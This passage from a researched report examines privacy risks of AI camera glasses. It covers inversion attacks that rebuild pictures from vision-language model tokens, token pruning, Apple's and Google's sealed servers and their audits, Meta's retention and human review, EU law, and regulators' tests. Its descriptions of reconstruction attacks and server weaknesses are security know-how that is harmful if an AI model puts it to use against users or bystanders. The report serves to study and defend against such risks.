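where $x_i$ is one of the attacker's $M$ pictures, $h_i$ the numbers the model produced from it, $g_\theta$ the reversing network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the penalty for differences between the rebuilt picture and the original. After training, the attacker applies the network to numbers from someone else's picture.

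Luo and colleagues attacked Gemma 3, Phi 4 Multimodal, Qwen 2.5 VL and Llama 4 Scout in a setting where strangers pool their computers and each computer runs a few layers of the model. The attacker was an ordinary participant who knew nothing about the layers on other machines. One attack rebuilt pictures patch by patch from the numbers a layer outputs, and it worked well on early layers, whose outputs keep much of the detail. Another used these numbers to guide an image generator. It recovered the general content at every layer, but such a generator can also invent plausible details.

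Some newer models put documents at particular risk. Zhou, Wu and Jiang (2026), in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, tested two models, Gemma4 and Fuyu, that skip the vision encoder and feed image patches almost directly to the language model. They tried to recover five-character access codes on artificial document pages from the models' tokens. They recovered 21 of 24 codes from Gemma4 and 22 of 24 from Fuyu. They recovered none from Qwen3-VL or InternVL, which have encoders, though they could still locate the code on the page.

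This result is only partly reassuring. Models with encoders can normally read text in pictures, so their tokens must contain the text in some form, even though this attack failed to decode it. For the encoder-free models, adding noise to the tokens did not prevent recovery. Merging neighbouring tokens prevented it, but also removes the fine detail an assistant would need to read a letter.

A company that runs the language model can extract information from the picture without rebuilding it, by giving the model the same tokens with a different question, such as "Who else is in the room?" Splitting a model therefore protects a picture mainly from people who intercept the tokens but lack the skill to use them.

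Shuffling the tokens does not help much either. When Leggio and colleagues tried it, the average similarity between the original pictures and those rebuilt by an ordinary reversing network fell from 0.700 to 0.246, on a scale where 1 means identical. But each token still contained clues to its original position, and once the researchers trained another network to restore the order, the rebuilt pictures were about as good as before. Dropping tokens gave more protection, but a third network could often fill the gaps from the remaining tokens. For one of the two models they tested, the similarity score stayed above 0.5 wherever they split the model.

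The defence retrains the device's part of the model to work without information about position. This kept the score below 0.4 for the other model, with a small loss of accuracy. A stronger version cut the score from 0.355 to 0.211 at one split point, but accuracy fell from 81.3% to 68.4%. These models only sort pictures into categories, and a model that answers open questions may depend more on knowing where things are.

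### Sending only the tokens a question needs

*Don't Send What You Don't Need* (Syfullah and Khalil, 2026) presents QPRIV-VL, which is built on LLaVA-1.5 and uses the question to decide which tokens leave the device. It resembles QGVM, but removes tokens after the encoder has processed the whole picture instead of blacking out pixels beforehand.

The software first scores how useful each patch is for the question, then decides how many tokens to keep:

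$$u_n = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q \cdot v_n}{\sqrt{256}}\right), \qquad k = \max\big(16,\ \text{round}(576\,(1-\rho))\big)$$

Here $q$ and $v_n$ are lists of 256 numbers that summarise the question and patch $n$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. For each picture and question, the software predicts $\rho$, the share of tokens to remove, and then sends the $k$ tokens with the highest scores.

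A second network estimates how sensitive each patch is, and the software removes more tokens if the picture seems sensitive. According to the formula Syfullah and Khalil give for normal use, however, sensitivity affects only how many tokens the software sends, and it chooses which ones by usefulness alone. If someone asks about a man's jacket, the tokens showing his face could still be sent because his face is close to what the question is about.

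The training data for this second network are also a poor match for a kitchen. Syfullah and Khalil used faces, chest X-rays and satellite images as examples of private pictures, and handwritten digits and small photos of everyday objects as examples of harmless ones. A network trained to classify handwritten digits as harmless may not classify a bank letter as sensitive.

QPRIV-VL kept about 40% of the tokens on average across six sets of questions. The table shows results for the three sets that use everyday photos, when the model is split between device and server. The last column shows results for a simpler rule that always removes the same share of tokens.

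| Question set | Correct with all 576 tokens | Correct with QPRIV-VL | Correct with the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 68.6% | 60.3% (318 tokens) | 66.4% (288 tokens) |
| OK-VQA | 54.5% | 41.3% (194 tokens) | 42.3% (173 tokens) |
| VQAv2 | 69.3% | 56.1% (296 tokens) | 60.2% (288 tokens) |

The simpler rule gave more correct answers with fewer tokens on all three sets in all four training arrangements that the researchers tested. Accuracy on everyday photos therefore does not justify the added complexity of QPRIV-VL's adaptive part. Across the four arrangements, QPRIV-VL was between 2 and about 14 percentage points less accurate than sending everything.

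Syfullah and Khalil argue for the adaptive method on privacy grounds, but they tested its privacy only on medical images. In the stronger of their two reconstruction attacks, QPRIV-VL increased the attacker's average squared error by roughly 57% on one set of scans and 68% on the other. On the first set, it protected images about as well as a rule that removed 90% of the tokens, yet it kept roughly four times as many tokens as that rule. This is a real advantage, but the weaker attack produced only blurred silhouettes even when the device sent every token. Kitchen photos with large, clear faces might give different results.

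Some information got through no matter what the software removed. Under every defence, an attacker could tell whether a picture was a CT scan, an MRI scan or an X-ray at least 95% of the time, because the overall pattern of light and dark reveals the type. In another test, the attacker guessed whether the user had asked a yes-or-no question or an open one. Accuracy fell from about 99% to between 76% and 79%, still well above chance. Similarly, a server might be able to tell a clinic from a kitchen using only a small part of the photo.

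QPRIV-VL also always sends at least 16 image tokens, even when the question does not require the picture. It sent 16 when the researchers asked "What is two plus two?" alongside a photo. Allowing it to send none would be closer to what Article 5(1)(c) requires.

The hardest obstacle for wearable devices is how much computation the user's side must still do. In both split arrangements, the user's side runs the encoders and 16 of the language model's 32 layers. Those layers make up about half of a 7-billion-parameter model, or roughly 7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A phone with that much memory to spare could instead run a compressed version of the entire model without sending any data.

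### Sealed servers

Large models need more computing power than a phone has, so they run on a server, but they cannot process encrypted pictures at a practical speed. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group, estimates that AI models need millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks these methods can handle. The server must therefore decrypt the picture. A sealed server is designed so that only the intended software can use the decrypted picture, and only until the user has an answer.

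Apple introduced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. The central technique is hardware attestation, which gives the user's device cryptographic proof of the software that a server is running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes roughly this procedure:

1. Apple publishes a digital fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log. It can add entries, but cannot remove one without detection.
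2. Security hardware in the server checks the software as it loads and issues a signed statement of what is running.
3. The user's device compares that statement with the log. If they do not match, it sends nothing.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address.

The other half of the design is stateless processing, which means the server deletes the data from each request once it has returned the answer. It has no general-purpose log in which a copy could remain. Staff cannot log in remotely, even during a breakdown. The server creates new encryption keys for its storage at every restart, which makes any data left there unreadable.

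Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to verify that the program behaves as promised. Apple publishes the finished programs and part of the source code for researchers to inspect. Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot compile that code and confirm that the result matches what Apple runs.

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the servers process data in protected hardware and discard it when the user's session ends. At launch, Google published fingerprints of the software but checked the servers' attestations internally, so outsiders could verify less than with Apple's system. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. Users of either system can see which requests their device has sent, in the network logs on Pixel phones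 and in a similar report on Apple devices.

### Weaknesses that reviewers found

Dittmar and colleagues examined Apple's software on Macs and an iPhone and confirmed that it follows the published procedure in most respects. The problems they found concern the digital tokens that prove a device may use the service. Apple calls some of these tokens "one-time", but its servers accepted the same one two to five times. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's source code.

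The flaw most relevant to privacy is that a server with access to certain values could work out which requests came from the same device. A series of photos from one home would reveal much more than a single photo, even without a name attached. Apple limits the risk by sending all the necessary values only to the server that processes the request. None of these flaws let the researchers read another person's request, and they found no sign that answers depended on earlier ones. That supports Apple's claim to store nothing, although a server could keep a copy without using it in later answers.

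Google commissioned the NCC Group review, on which ten consultants spent 100 person-days. Anderson and colleagues found that someone who could observe the timing of traffic through the relay might identify a user under certain conditions, but rated this as hard to exploit. Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes it difficult to match a request to a person. The review left out the phone apps and the AMD technology that isolates some of the servers, so it does not cover the whole path of the data.

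Anderson and colleagues mainly conclude that users are well protected against a dishonest employee, but that data could still be exposed if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. They regard this as unavoidable, because whoever designs the chips could build in a way to copy the data. The result is strong for a user who mainly worries about hackers or a curious engineer, but it offers much less to someone who distrusts Google itself or expects a government to put pressure on the company.

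Both systems are still changing. In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google's servers with Nvidia chips, and that the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer. To avoid relying on a single supplier, Apple requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak data. Trail of Bits, a security firm, lists a September 2026 audit of "Secure Server-Side Memory" for Private AI Compute. Judging by the title, Google is working on a way for the system to retain data, which would be a significant change from discarding it after each session.

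### Whether this counts as minimisation

Processing data on the device or on a sealed server limits who sees it and for how long, but does not determine whether a camera captures a bystander or whether software analyses the picture. Suppose the wearer who wanted to know the name of the woman on the train had glasses that recognised faces entirely on his phone. No company would see her face, and the phone could delete the photo within a second, but he would still learn her name. A sealed server could give him the same answer.

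The companies make their promises to the user. Apple says that nobody else can access "personal user data", but if a woman sends a photo of her kitchen with her husband in it, that phrase has to cover his face and whatever is on his screen, even though he did not send the request and the answer goes to her. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* reports that one of the first features to use Google's system was Recorder, which summarises recordings. Such recordings will often include people who do not own the phone.

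There is still a good argument that both designs minimise data. Both fit the broad definition from Staab and colleagues, because at least one possible adversary sees less. With a local model, neither the company nor anyone who breaks into its servers sees anything. Bystanders benefit too. A company that stored pictures from millions of glasses could search them for one person across many places and years, which no single wearer could do. If the company never receives the pictures, or actually deletes them within seconds, it cannot build that archive.

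The choice between device and cloud affects data minimisation as well as security, though the opposing view treats it as security alone. The GDPR separates the two principles: Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what the purpose requires, and Article 5(1)(f) covers security. A server that receives the whole kitchen photo in order to read one letter also receives the laptop screen. Encrypting the photo and deleting it quickly makes a leak less likely, but the screen is still not needed to read the letter.

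This objection is much stronger against sealed servers than against local models. A local model reduces the company's collection to zero, which is minimisation by any reasonable definition, even though the wearer's device still records too much. With a sealed server, the same picture still leaves the house, and only the way the company handles it afterwards improves.

Sealed servers may encourage companies to process more data. Google's brief describes assistants that understand the user's "ambient environment", and says that data such as "audio context" has historically stayed on the device. It presents the sealed system as a way to use larger cloud models on such data without giving up privacy. That may be a fair exchange for the user, but it also sends recordings of other people in the room out of the building.

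A manufacturer can avoid much of this by combining the methods. The phone could crop the photo to the letter and send only the crop to a sealed server, so that even a serious failure would expose only the letter. But cropping won't protect the wearer's husband if she asks what he has on his laptop, because the phone will send a crop of his screen.

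## Storage, human review and AI training

A recording has served its original purpose once the assistant has answered the question. The company could then delete it, but many companies keep recordings of real requests because they help engineers find mistakes and train new models. These new purposes change how much data counts as necessary. An assistant reading a letter aloud needs one picture for a few seconds, whereas a company training a model can use millions of pictures over several years.

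### What Meta keeps after an answer

Suppose a woman wearing Meta's glasses says, "Hey Meta, what does this letter say?" while her husband is on the phone to his bank behind her. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), which took effect on 22 July 2025, the sound passes through these stages:

1. The glasses record her question along with any background sound, which Meta counts as part of the "voice interaction". The recording may therefore include her husband's call.
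2. Meta turns the recording into a transcript and adds related data, such as the length of the audio and the hardware version of the glasses.
3. Meta uses the recording and transcript to carry out the request.
4. By default, Meta then stores both for up to a year to improve its products, which includes training its speech technology.
5. Software and "trained reviewers" work through stored recordings. Meta changes the pitch of the voices before reviewers listen.
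6. The wearer can delete the recording and transcript in the app, and Meta then stops using them.

Her husband can't delete anything, because the recording belongs to her account. The change of pitch makes his voice harder to recognise, but a reviewer could still hear him give his name and account number. The reviewer may work for an outside vendor, since Meta's notice for India mentions vendors as well as employees.

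Even occasional review reaches most regular users eventually. If reviewers listen to a share $p$ of recordings, chosen at random, the chance that they hear at least one of a wearer's $n$ recordings is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Someone who asks ten questions a day generates 3,650 recordings in a year. If reviewers heard one recording in a thousand, chosen at random, the chance that they would hear at least one of that person's recordings would be about 97%.

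Meta also keeps recordings made when the glasses activate by accident. If its software detects the mistake, Meta labels the recording a "false wake" and deletes it within 90 days of detection. If the software misses the mistake, Meta presumably keeps the recording for up to a year, like any other. An accidental recording contains no request, so the only reason to keep it is to improve the detector, and 90 days is a long time for that.

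Owners of Ray-Ban Stories, an older model that the same notice covers, can choose whether Meta stores their recordings. If they switch storage off, Meta deletes each recording immediately after processing it, no reviewer hears it, and the voice controls still work. Meta's notice for Canada describes the same arrangement. Meta therefore does not need to store recordings to carry out spoken requests, and has to justify storing them by the separate purpose of improving its products.

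Meta removed this choice for many owners of its newer glasses in April 2025. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) quotes an email telling customers that Meta would store voice recordings by default and that Meta AI could use the camera unless they turned off "Hey Meta". Wearers who object to storage have to delete recordings afterwards. According to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, people in the EU can still refuse storage but people in the United States cannot. Since Meta can offer the choice in the EU, technical limits are unlikely to explain why it doesn't do so elsewhere.

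Meta has a different rule for pictures. A Meta spokesperson said that photos and videos stay on the user's phone and that Meta does not use them for AI training unless the user shares them with Meta AI, a cloud service or another company's product, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). This protects unshared holiday photos, but a user who asks the assistant to read a letter shares a picture of it with Meta AI.

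Companies can also use conversations with an AI assistant for advertising. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the advertising industry, reports that Meta confirmed in October 2025 that it would use people's interactions with Meta AI to personalise advertising from that December. A wearer who asks about a letter wants only an answer, but Meta could then also use her question to improve a product, train a model and choose an advertisement.

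### What labellers in Kenya saw

Technology companies often hire contractors to label pictures, because models learn more easily from pictures that people have described. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* reports that on 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation of Sama, a company in Nairobi that labelled data for Meta. The journalists had interviewed more than 30 Sama employees, though some worked on other projects.

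"We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said, Fortune (2026) reported in March. Others described people using the toilet, undressing and having sex, and some had seen credit card details, according to PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026). One labeller did not think the people in the videos knew they were being recorded. Some workers felt unable to refuse a task. They also said that Sama banned personal phones in the office to prevent leaks, according to Business Standard (2026). The ban makes copying harder but does not change what the labellers see.

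How these recordings reached Nairobi is less clear. Fortune connects them to users who agreed to share data for AI training. The Decoder reports that the assistant automatically processes speech, images and sometimes video, that Meta may share these with third parties, and that users cannot turn the processing off. UploadVR describes how accidental recordings could contribute. After an update, the glasses began taking a picture whenever a request seemed to need one, so they may photograph a bedroom if they wrongly detect "Hey Meta". A feature called Live AI, available in the United States and Canada, can also send video.

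These explanations can all be true for different recordings. An ordinary question produces a single picture, so the videos that workers described more likely came from Live AI or from clips that users had agreed to share. But a wearer who agrees to share clips may not realise that a person will watch them, and a partner who walks into the room has not agreed to any recording or sharing.

According to *Eyes Wide Open?*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Meta replied that its privacy notice discloses human review and that it first filters the material, including by blurring faces. Workers told the journalists that the blurring often fails. Both could be right, because a filter can work most of the time and still miss many people. If Meta's filter missed people at the same rate as MIRAGE's detector, labellers would still see about 24,000 of every million people unblurred. Blurring faces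 also leaves naked bodies and bank cards visible.

The UK's ICO called the allegations "concerning" and wrote to Meta for information. In the United States, lawyers sued Meta and EssilorLuxottica, arguing that phrases such as "built for your privacy" had misled buyers, as heise online's *Meta Ray-Bans* reports. They have since amended the complaint to cover bystanders as well as buyers, according to a September article in Fortune (2026). Meta also ended its contract with Sama, which had labelled the data, but this did not change what the glasses recorded. The contract ended less than two months after the investigation appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), which cites the BBC.

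Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports that Dutch groups asked a court in Amsterdam on 26 November to halt sales of Meta's smart glasses and to bar the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The court should rule by 24 December.

### Earlier leaks and orders to delete

The Kenyan workers' accounts resemble an earlier case involving robot vacuum cleaners. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that labellers in Venezuela had posted pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba to closed social media groups. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot had passed the pictures to a labelling company, Scale AI. iRobot said the robots were development models that had never been on sale, and that the people who took them home had signed agreements. Their consent may have made the recording lawful, but a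 contractor still copied the pictures.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought two cases in 2023 that dealt with data deletion. In the Alexa case, it alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and had kept some transcripts even after parents asked it to delete their children's data. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete children's inactive accounts, and not create or improve its products using data that people had asked it to delete.

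The other case concerned Ring, Amazon's home camera company. The FTC alleged that Ring had given employees and contractors far too much access to customers' videos, that one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in private areas of their homes, and that Ring had used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete videos, along with the models and algorithms it had derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Amazon settled both cases but denied breaking the law.

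The Ring order matters most for AI training. If a regulator can order only the deletion of videos, a company may still benefit from a model it has already trained on them. An order to delete the model as well removes that benefit and gives the company a reason to check, before training, whether it has the right to use the videos.

### Why companies want real recordings

Companies have a serious case for using this data. Meta argues that reviewers can check whether the glasses did what the wearer asked and find requests that machines are likely to misinterpret. It also says stored recordings help its products interpret regional dialects. Someone whose accent is rare in the training data may otherwise have to repeat requests.

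A similar argument applies to pictures. People usually post carefully framed photos, but a blind person asking about a letter may hold it at an angle, in bad light, with half the page out of view. A model trained only on tidy pictures would probably do worse on that letter, and its mistakes would harm the people who most need the glasses.

This justifies training on some real recordings, but not on everyone's by default. PPC Land cites a survey in which only 7% of Meta's German users wanted the company to train AI on their data. If 7% of the people who bought the seven million pairs of glasses Meta sold in 2025 volunteered, the company would have about 490,000 wearers to learn from. Volunteers might differ from other users, and Meta would need to seek out volunteers with unusual accents or poor eyesight. But extra data eventually adds very little, as Shanmugam and colleagues found with film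 and business ratings.

Volunteers cannot solve the problem of bystanders. A wearer can offer recordings of her own voice and kitchen, but not her husband's phone call.

### Whether the law allows training on bystanders

A company that wants to train AI on personal data in the EU needs a legal basis, which in practice usually means consent or legitimate interest. To rely on legitimate interest, it must have a genuine interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that the interests of the people affected do not outweigh its own.

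In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train AI on adult EU users' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI unless they objected. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency injunction. The court refused on 23 May, finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interest to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta started training four days later.

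Hamburg's data protection authority, which took part in that hearing, published a report on Ray-Ban Meta glasses in September 2026. According to PPC Land, the authority thinks the Cologne ruling does not cover the glasses. The people in the Cologne case had Meta accounts and had chosen to make their posts public. Meta had also run information campaigns and given them a way to object before training began. A person recorded by the glasses on a train has no such relationship with Meta and probably doesn't know about the recording, so they cannot object before Meta receives it. Meta lets non-users object later, but the objection does not apply to past use and is more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out.

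The authority reached its conclusion in several steps:

- The household exemption ends once AI training is on. The recording then goes to a global company for a purpose that has nothing to do with the wearer's private life.
- The wearer and Meta become joint controllers of the bystanders' data used for training. The authority relies partly on *Fashion ID*, in which the EU's highest court held a shop jointly responsible with Facebook for data collected through a "Like" button on the shop's website.
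- Each joint controller needs a legal basis. Consent normally fails because bystanders do not know that any AI is involved, let alone that a company may use the recording for training.
- Legitimate interest normally fails at the balancing stage. Bystanders did not provide the data, have no dealings with Meta and cannot object in time, and the effects of training are hard to predict or undo.

The reasoning about bystanders is persuasive, because the Cologne court's decision depended on facts that are absent on a train. The conclusion about wearers is harsher, since someone who leaves a default setting unchanged may become legally responsible for a training programme she has barely heard of. This gives her a strong reason to switch training off, but Meta chose the default and could change it for everyone at once.

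The Hamburg report is a regulator's opinion, and the Cologne decision came from emergency proceedings, so neither settles the matter. According to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), the Hamburg authority says only that Meta will "usually" lack a legal basis for training on the recordings.

### Whether a trained model still contains the data

Hamburg's point that training is hard to undo draws on Opinion 28/2024, which the EDPB issued in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract those data from it, on purpose or through ordinary questions. Authorities have to judge this case by case and cannot assume that a model is anonymous because it consists of numbers.

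The opinion also advises authorities assessing a claim of legitimate interest to consider what people could reasonably expect, including whether they knew their data were online. Measures such as masking personal data or offering an unconditional opt-out can strengthen a company's claim. According to the opinion, if a company has trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to delete part of the training data or, where that would not be enough, the whole dataset or even the model.

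Hamburg's authority (HmbBfDI, 2024) had taken a different view a few months before the opinion. It argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. On this view, people could demand access, correction or deletion for an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. The authority also argued that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

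This disagreement affects people whose images end up in training data. On the 2024 Hamburg view, deletion applies only to the dataset, and the company can keep using a model trained on it. On the EDPB's view, the company has to show that nobody can realistically extract the data from the model. But bystanders first have to find out that Meta used their data. The activist and law student Theresia Crone told Soares that this is very difficult to prove, because outsiders cannot see what a company trains on.

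### The EU data omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The proposed Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

National governments changed their minds about this article several times in 2026. In April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, the Council of the EU, which represents them, explicitly opposed it. In May, Tar and Newman (2026) reported that similar language had returned in a new draft. By September the language was in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no rule by itself. Industry groups complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this did not give businesses enough certainty and that countries might interpret it differently.

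The industry groups largely got their way. On 21 October the governments agreed a position that puts the rule back into the law as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives a detailed summary of the text. The parts most relevant to camera glasses are these:

| Subject | GDPR today | Council position |
|---|---|---|
| AI training without consent | Companies often rely on legitimate interest, but lawyers dispute when they may | The law names legitimate interest as a possible basis for developing and operating AI |
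| Objecting | People can object on grounds relating to their situation, and a company with compelling reasons can continue | The same right, expressly extended to all AI processing whatever its legal basis |
| Health and other sensitive data | Banned unless an exception applies | New exception for data that end up in training material incidentally |
| Pseudonymised data | Disputed when they count as personal data for a recipient | Not personal data for a third party who cannot identify the person |

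Soares reports that the Council's text removes an unconditional right to object. The Commission had only proposed that right, so people would lose a substantial improvement but nothing they have now. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that people would have to justify their objections while companies could continue using the data.

According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the new article would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", because it treats the company's interest as prevailing. Cornelißen disagrees, arguing that the balancing test remains because it is part of legitimate interest. Cornelißen's reading fits the reported wording better. If it is right, Hamburg's objection would still apply, because the authority argues that bystanders' interests outweigh the company's in that test. However, a company would find it easier to defend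 training in court if the law named it as a legitimate interest. Noyb is also right that the safeguards in the text mostly repeat existing duties.

The exception for sensitive data could matter even more for glasses. A camera worn all day will pick up letters from clinics, wheelchairs and religious clothing without anyone intending to collect health or religious data. Under the Council's text, a company that finds such data in its training material must delete them. If that is technically impossible, it must prevent them from appearing in the model's answers or reaching third parties. This fallback depends on models reliably withholding private information, which they often failed to do in the tests by Cao and colleagues. Those tests concerned pictures shown to the model rather than its training data, but they still give reason to doubt that the fallback would work.

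The rule on pseudonymised data would probably not exempt a labelling company like Sama from the GDPR, because under the Council's text anyone who processes data on another company's behalf remains covered, even if they cannot identify the people in the pictures.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament is expected to agree its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

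According to noyb, Germany supported the Council's position, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. The German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe concern trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so the vote is not evidence that Germany opposes the article on AI training. According to Agence Europe (2026), the EU's data protection authorities had supported the Commission's version in February, provided that it included safeguards.

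### Controls that work after upload

Short retention is the simplest control because it limits every later use. If a wearer makes $r$ recordings a day and the company keeps each for $T$ days, it holds

$$N = r \times T$$

recordings at any time. With ten requests a day, a year's retention means 3,650 recordings, and a day's retention means ten. A thief, a curious employee or a court order can reach only what is still there. A company should delete accidental recordings as soon as it detects them.

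Deletion also has to reach every copy. One spoken question can leave behind a recording, a transcript, a log entry, a labeller's description, a backup and a place in a training set. The Hamburg authority found that deleting a chat in Meta's app left the same request in a separate voice log. A company can avoid this by giving each request an identifier and attaching it to everything derived from that request, including the files it sends to contractors. A recording's influence is hardest to remove from a trained model. The only certain way is to train the model again without the recording, which is expensive, so the company should handle objections and deletion requests before training starts.

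Leaving training off by default protects people who never open the settings, and it is the only default that gives any protection to bystanders, who can't change the settings. A wearer could still send a failed request for review by tapping "wrong answer". The company would then receive the cases it can learn most from, instead of a year of ordinary conversation. Sending a request should be a separate choice each time, because someone who reports a misread menu has not agreed to share later pictures, which might be taken in her bathroom.

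The company should redact recordings before anyone sees them, and preferably before storing them. The Kenyan workers' accounts show why blurring faces is not enough. Software should throw out whole clips that seem to show nudity, bathrooms or bank cards, because losing some useful training material does much less harm than showing a labeller someone undressing. Labellers should be able to reject any such clip the software misses and have it deleted, without losing pay. If a reviewer only needs to know why the glasses misread the date on a medicine box, the company can crop the picture to the date and delete the rest before the reviewer opens it.

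## What regulators found when they tested camera glasses

Most public information about the data camera glasses collect comes from the companies that sell them. In autumn 2026, two data protection authorities published their own tests. Hamburg's authority took apart one of Meta's models and examined its app, and the Dutch authority studied six models on sale in the Netherlands. Both found that bystanders can easily miss the light that is supposed to warn them of a recording. The Hamburg investigators could not find out how much of a scene the glasses upload, because encryption hid most of the data passing between the app and Meta's servers.

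### How Hamburg examined Meta's glasses

The Hamburg authority published its 53-page report on 10 September 2026. The team included specialists in social networks, technical data protection and the law on AI, according to Reuter (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*. They concentrated on the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, which came out in 2023, and compared its recording light with that of the second generation. PPC Land (2026) describes four methods:

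1. The investigators used the glasses in a laboratory and observed what activated the assistant and when the light came on.
2. They dismantled the frame to inspect the memory chip.
3. They ran the Meta AI app on a Google Pixel 7 phone, intercepted its traffic with Meta's servers and read the files it stored on the phone.
4. In March and April 2026 they requested copies of the account's data through Meta's settings, as any user can.

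The frame contains a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones and 32 gigabytes of storage, enough for thousands of photos. The investigators could not reach any contacts on the memory chip or read it with standard adapters, so they could not check whether the glasses keep pictures that the app does not show, or whether deleted pictures are really gone.

Meta did best on the wake phrase. "Hey Meta" and "OK Meta" worked almost exclusively for the wearer, which the authority attributes to microphone placement. False activations were rare and came from similar words, such as "metamorphosis", and the glasses usually detected the error and stopped recording. That seems much better than the smart speakers that television shows set off in 2020, but the difference cannot be measured without an hourly rate for the glasses. A stranger talking on a bus is unlikely to start a recording by accident, but a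 recording the wearer starts can include the stranger's voice because Meta counts background sound as part of the interaction.

### What the app sends and keeps

Encryption stops other people on the same network from seeing a wearer's pictures, but it also stopped the investigators from seeing whether, when a wearer asks about a letter, Meta receives a picture of only the letter or of the whole kitchen.

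They could decrypt one channel, a diagnostic log. According to PPC Land, every time the app synchronised, it sent the device's model, the versions of its operating system and kernel (the system's core), and a persistent identifier. The first three are fairly easy to defend, because a fault may affect only one model or version. The identifier lets Meta recognise the same device in every report. An engineer counting the devices that have a fault could probably use a random number that changes every week instead.

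The app also kept a log on the phone of every spoken request, with the time and the text of the answer the glasses read out. If a user asks what a letter says, the log could preserve its contents after the user throws the letter away.

Deleting all this takes several steps. When the authority tested the app in autumn 2025, wearers could not delete their conversations with Meta AI in bulk. An update in spring 2026 added a "Delete All Chats" button, but the same requests remain in the Voice Activity Log until the wearer clears that too, from a different menu. If a wearer withdraws consent to the storage of voice recordings, Meta stops saving new ones but keeps the old ones. The app's "Data & Privacy" section offers only an export, and the setting that stops storage is several menus down, under the device settings. A wearer who deletes her chats and switches off storage could reasonably think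 she has finished, even though Meta still has her earlier recordings.

The investigators found that the software detects faces and covers them with a circle before it stores some images locally. They could not read the uploads, so they could not tell whether Meta's servers receive the uncovered faces.

### How visible the recording light is

Meta advertises the white light on the front of its glasses as "a light you can't miss" and says it tested the brightness so that people can see it even during the day. The Hamburg authority found it essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Only people standing close to the wearer and looking almost straight at the glasses could regularly notice it. A sunny street can be several hundred times brighter than a living room, which makes such a small lamp hard to see.

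What the light does also depends on the model and the task:

| Task | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a photo | Bright flash of about one second | Brief blink, according to Meta |
| Recording video | Alternates between dim and bright | Alternates between off and bright, which is easier to notice |
| Asking Meta AI about the surroundings | Glows dimly | Stays off |

The last row is the most troubling. On the newer glasses, the light warns bystanders about gallery photos but stays off when the glasses take a picture to answer a question. Meta describes the light as a sign that the glasses are capturing content "for your gallery", and a picture taken for the assistant is not meant for the gallery. But Meta says that gallery photos stay on the phone unless the user shares them, whereas a picture for the assistant goes to Meta.

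Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* describes a feature that automatically takes quick images to recognise moments such as a birthday cake or a goal, then records a video clip. According to the help page, the light comes on when autocapture records a video. A bystander would also want to know whether it comes on for the quick images, since the software has to analyse them to select what to film.

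Germany's Federal Network Agency, which can ban recording devices disguised as everyday objects, reached the opposite conclusion about the same light. It considers the light noticeable and sees no grounds to ban the glasses (Nicolaus, 2026, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*). The Hamburg result is more convincing because it separates AI questions from ordinary recording and indoor from outdoor light. However, the report does not state the distances and angles at which the investigators looked at the light (Nicolaus, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*), so another laboratory cannot repeat the test exactly.

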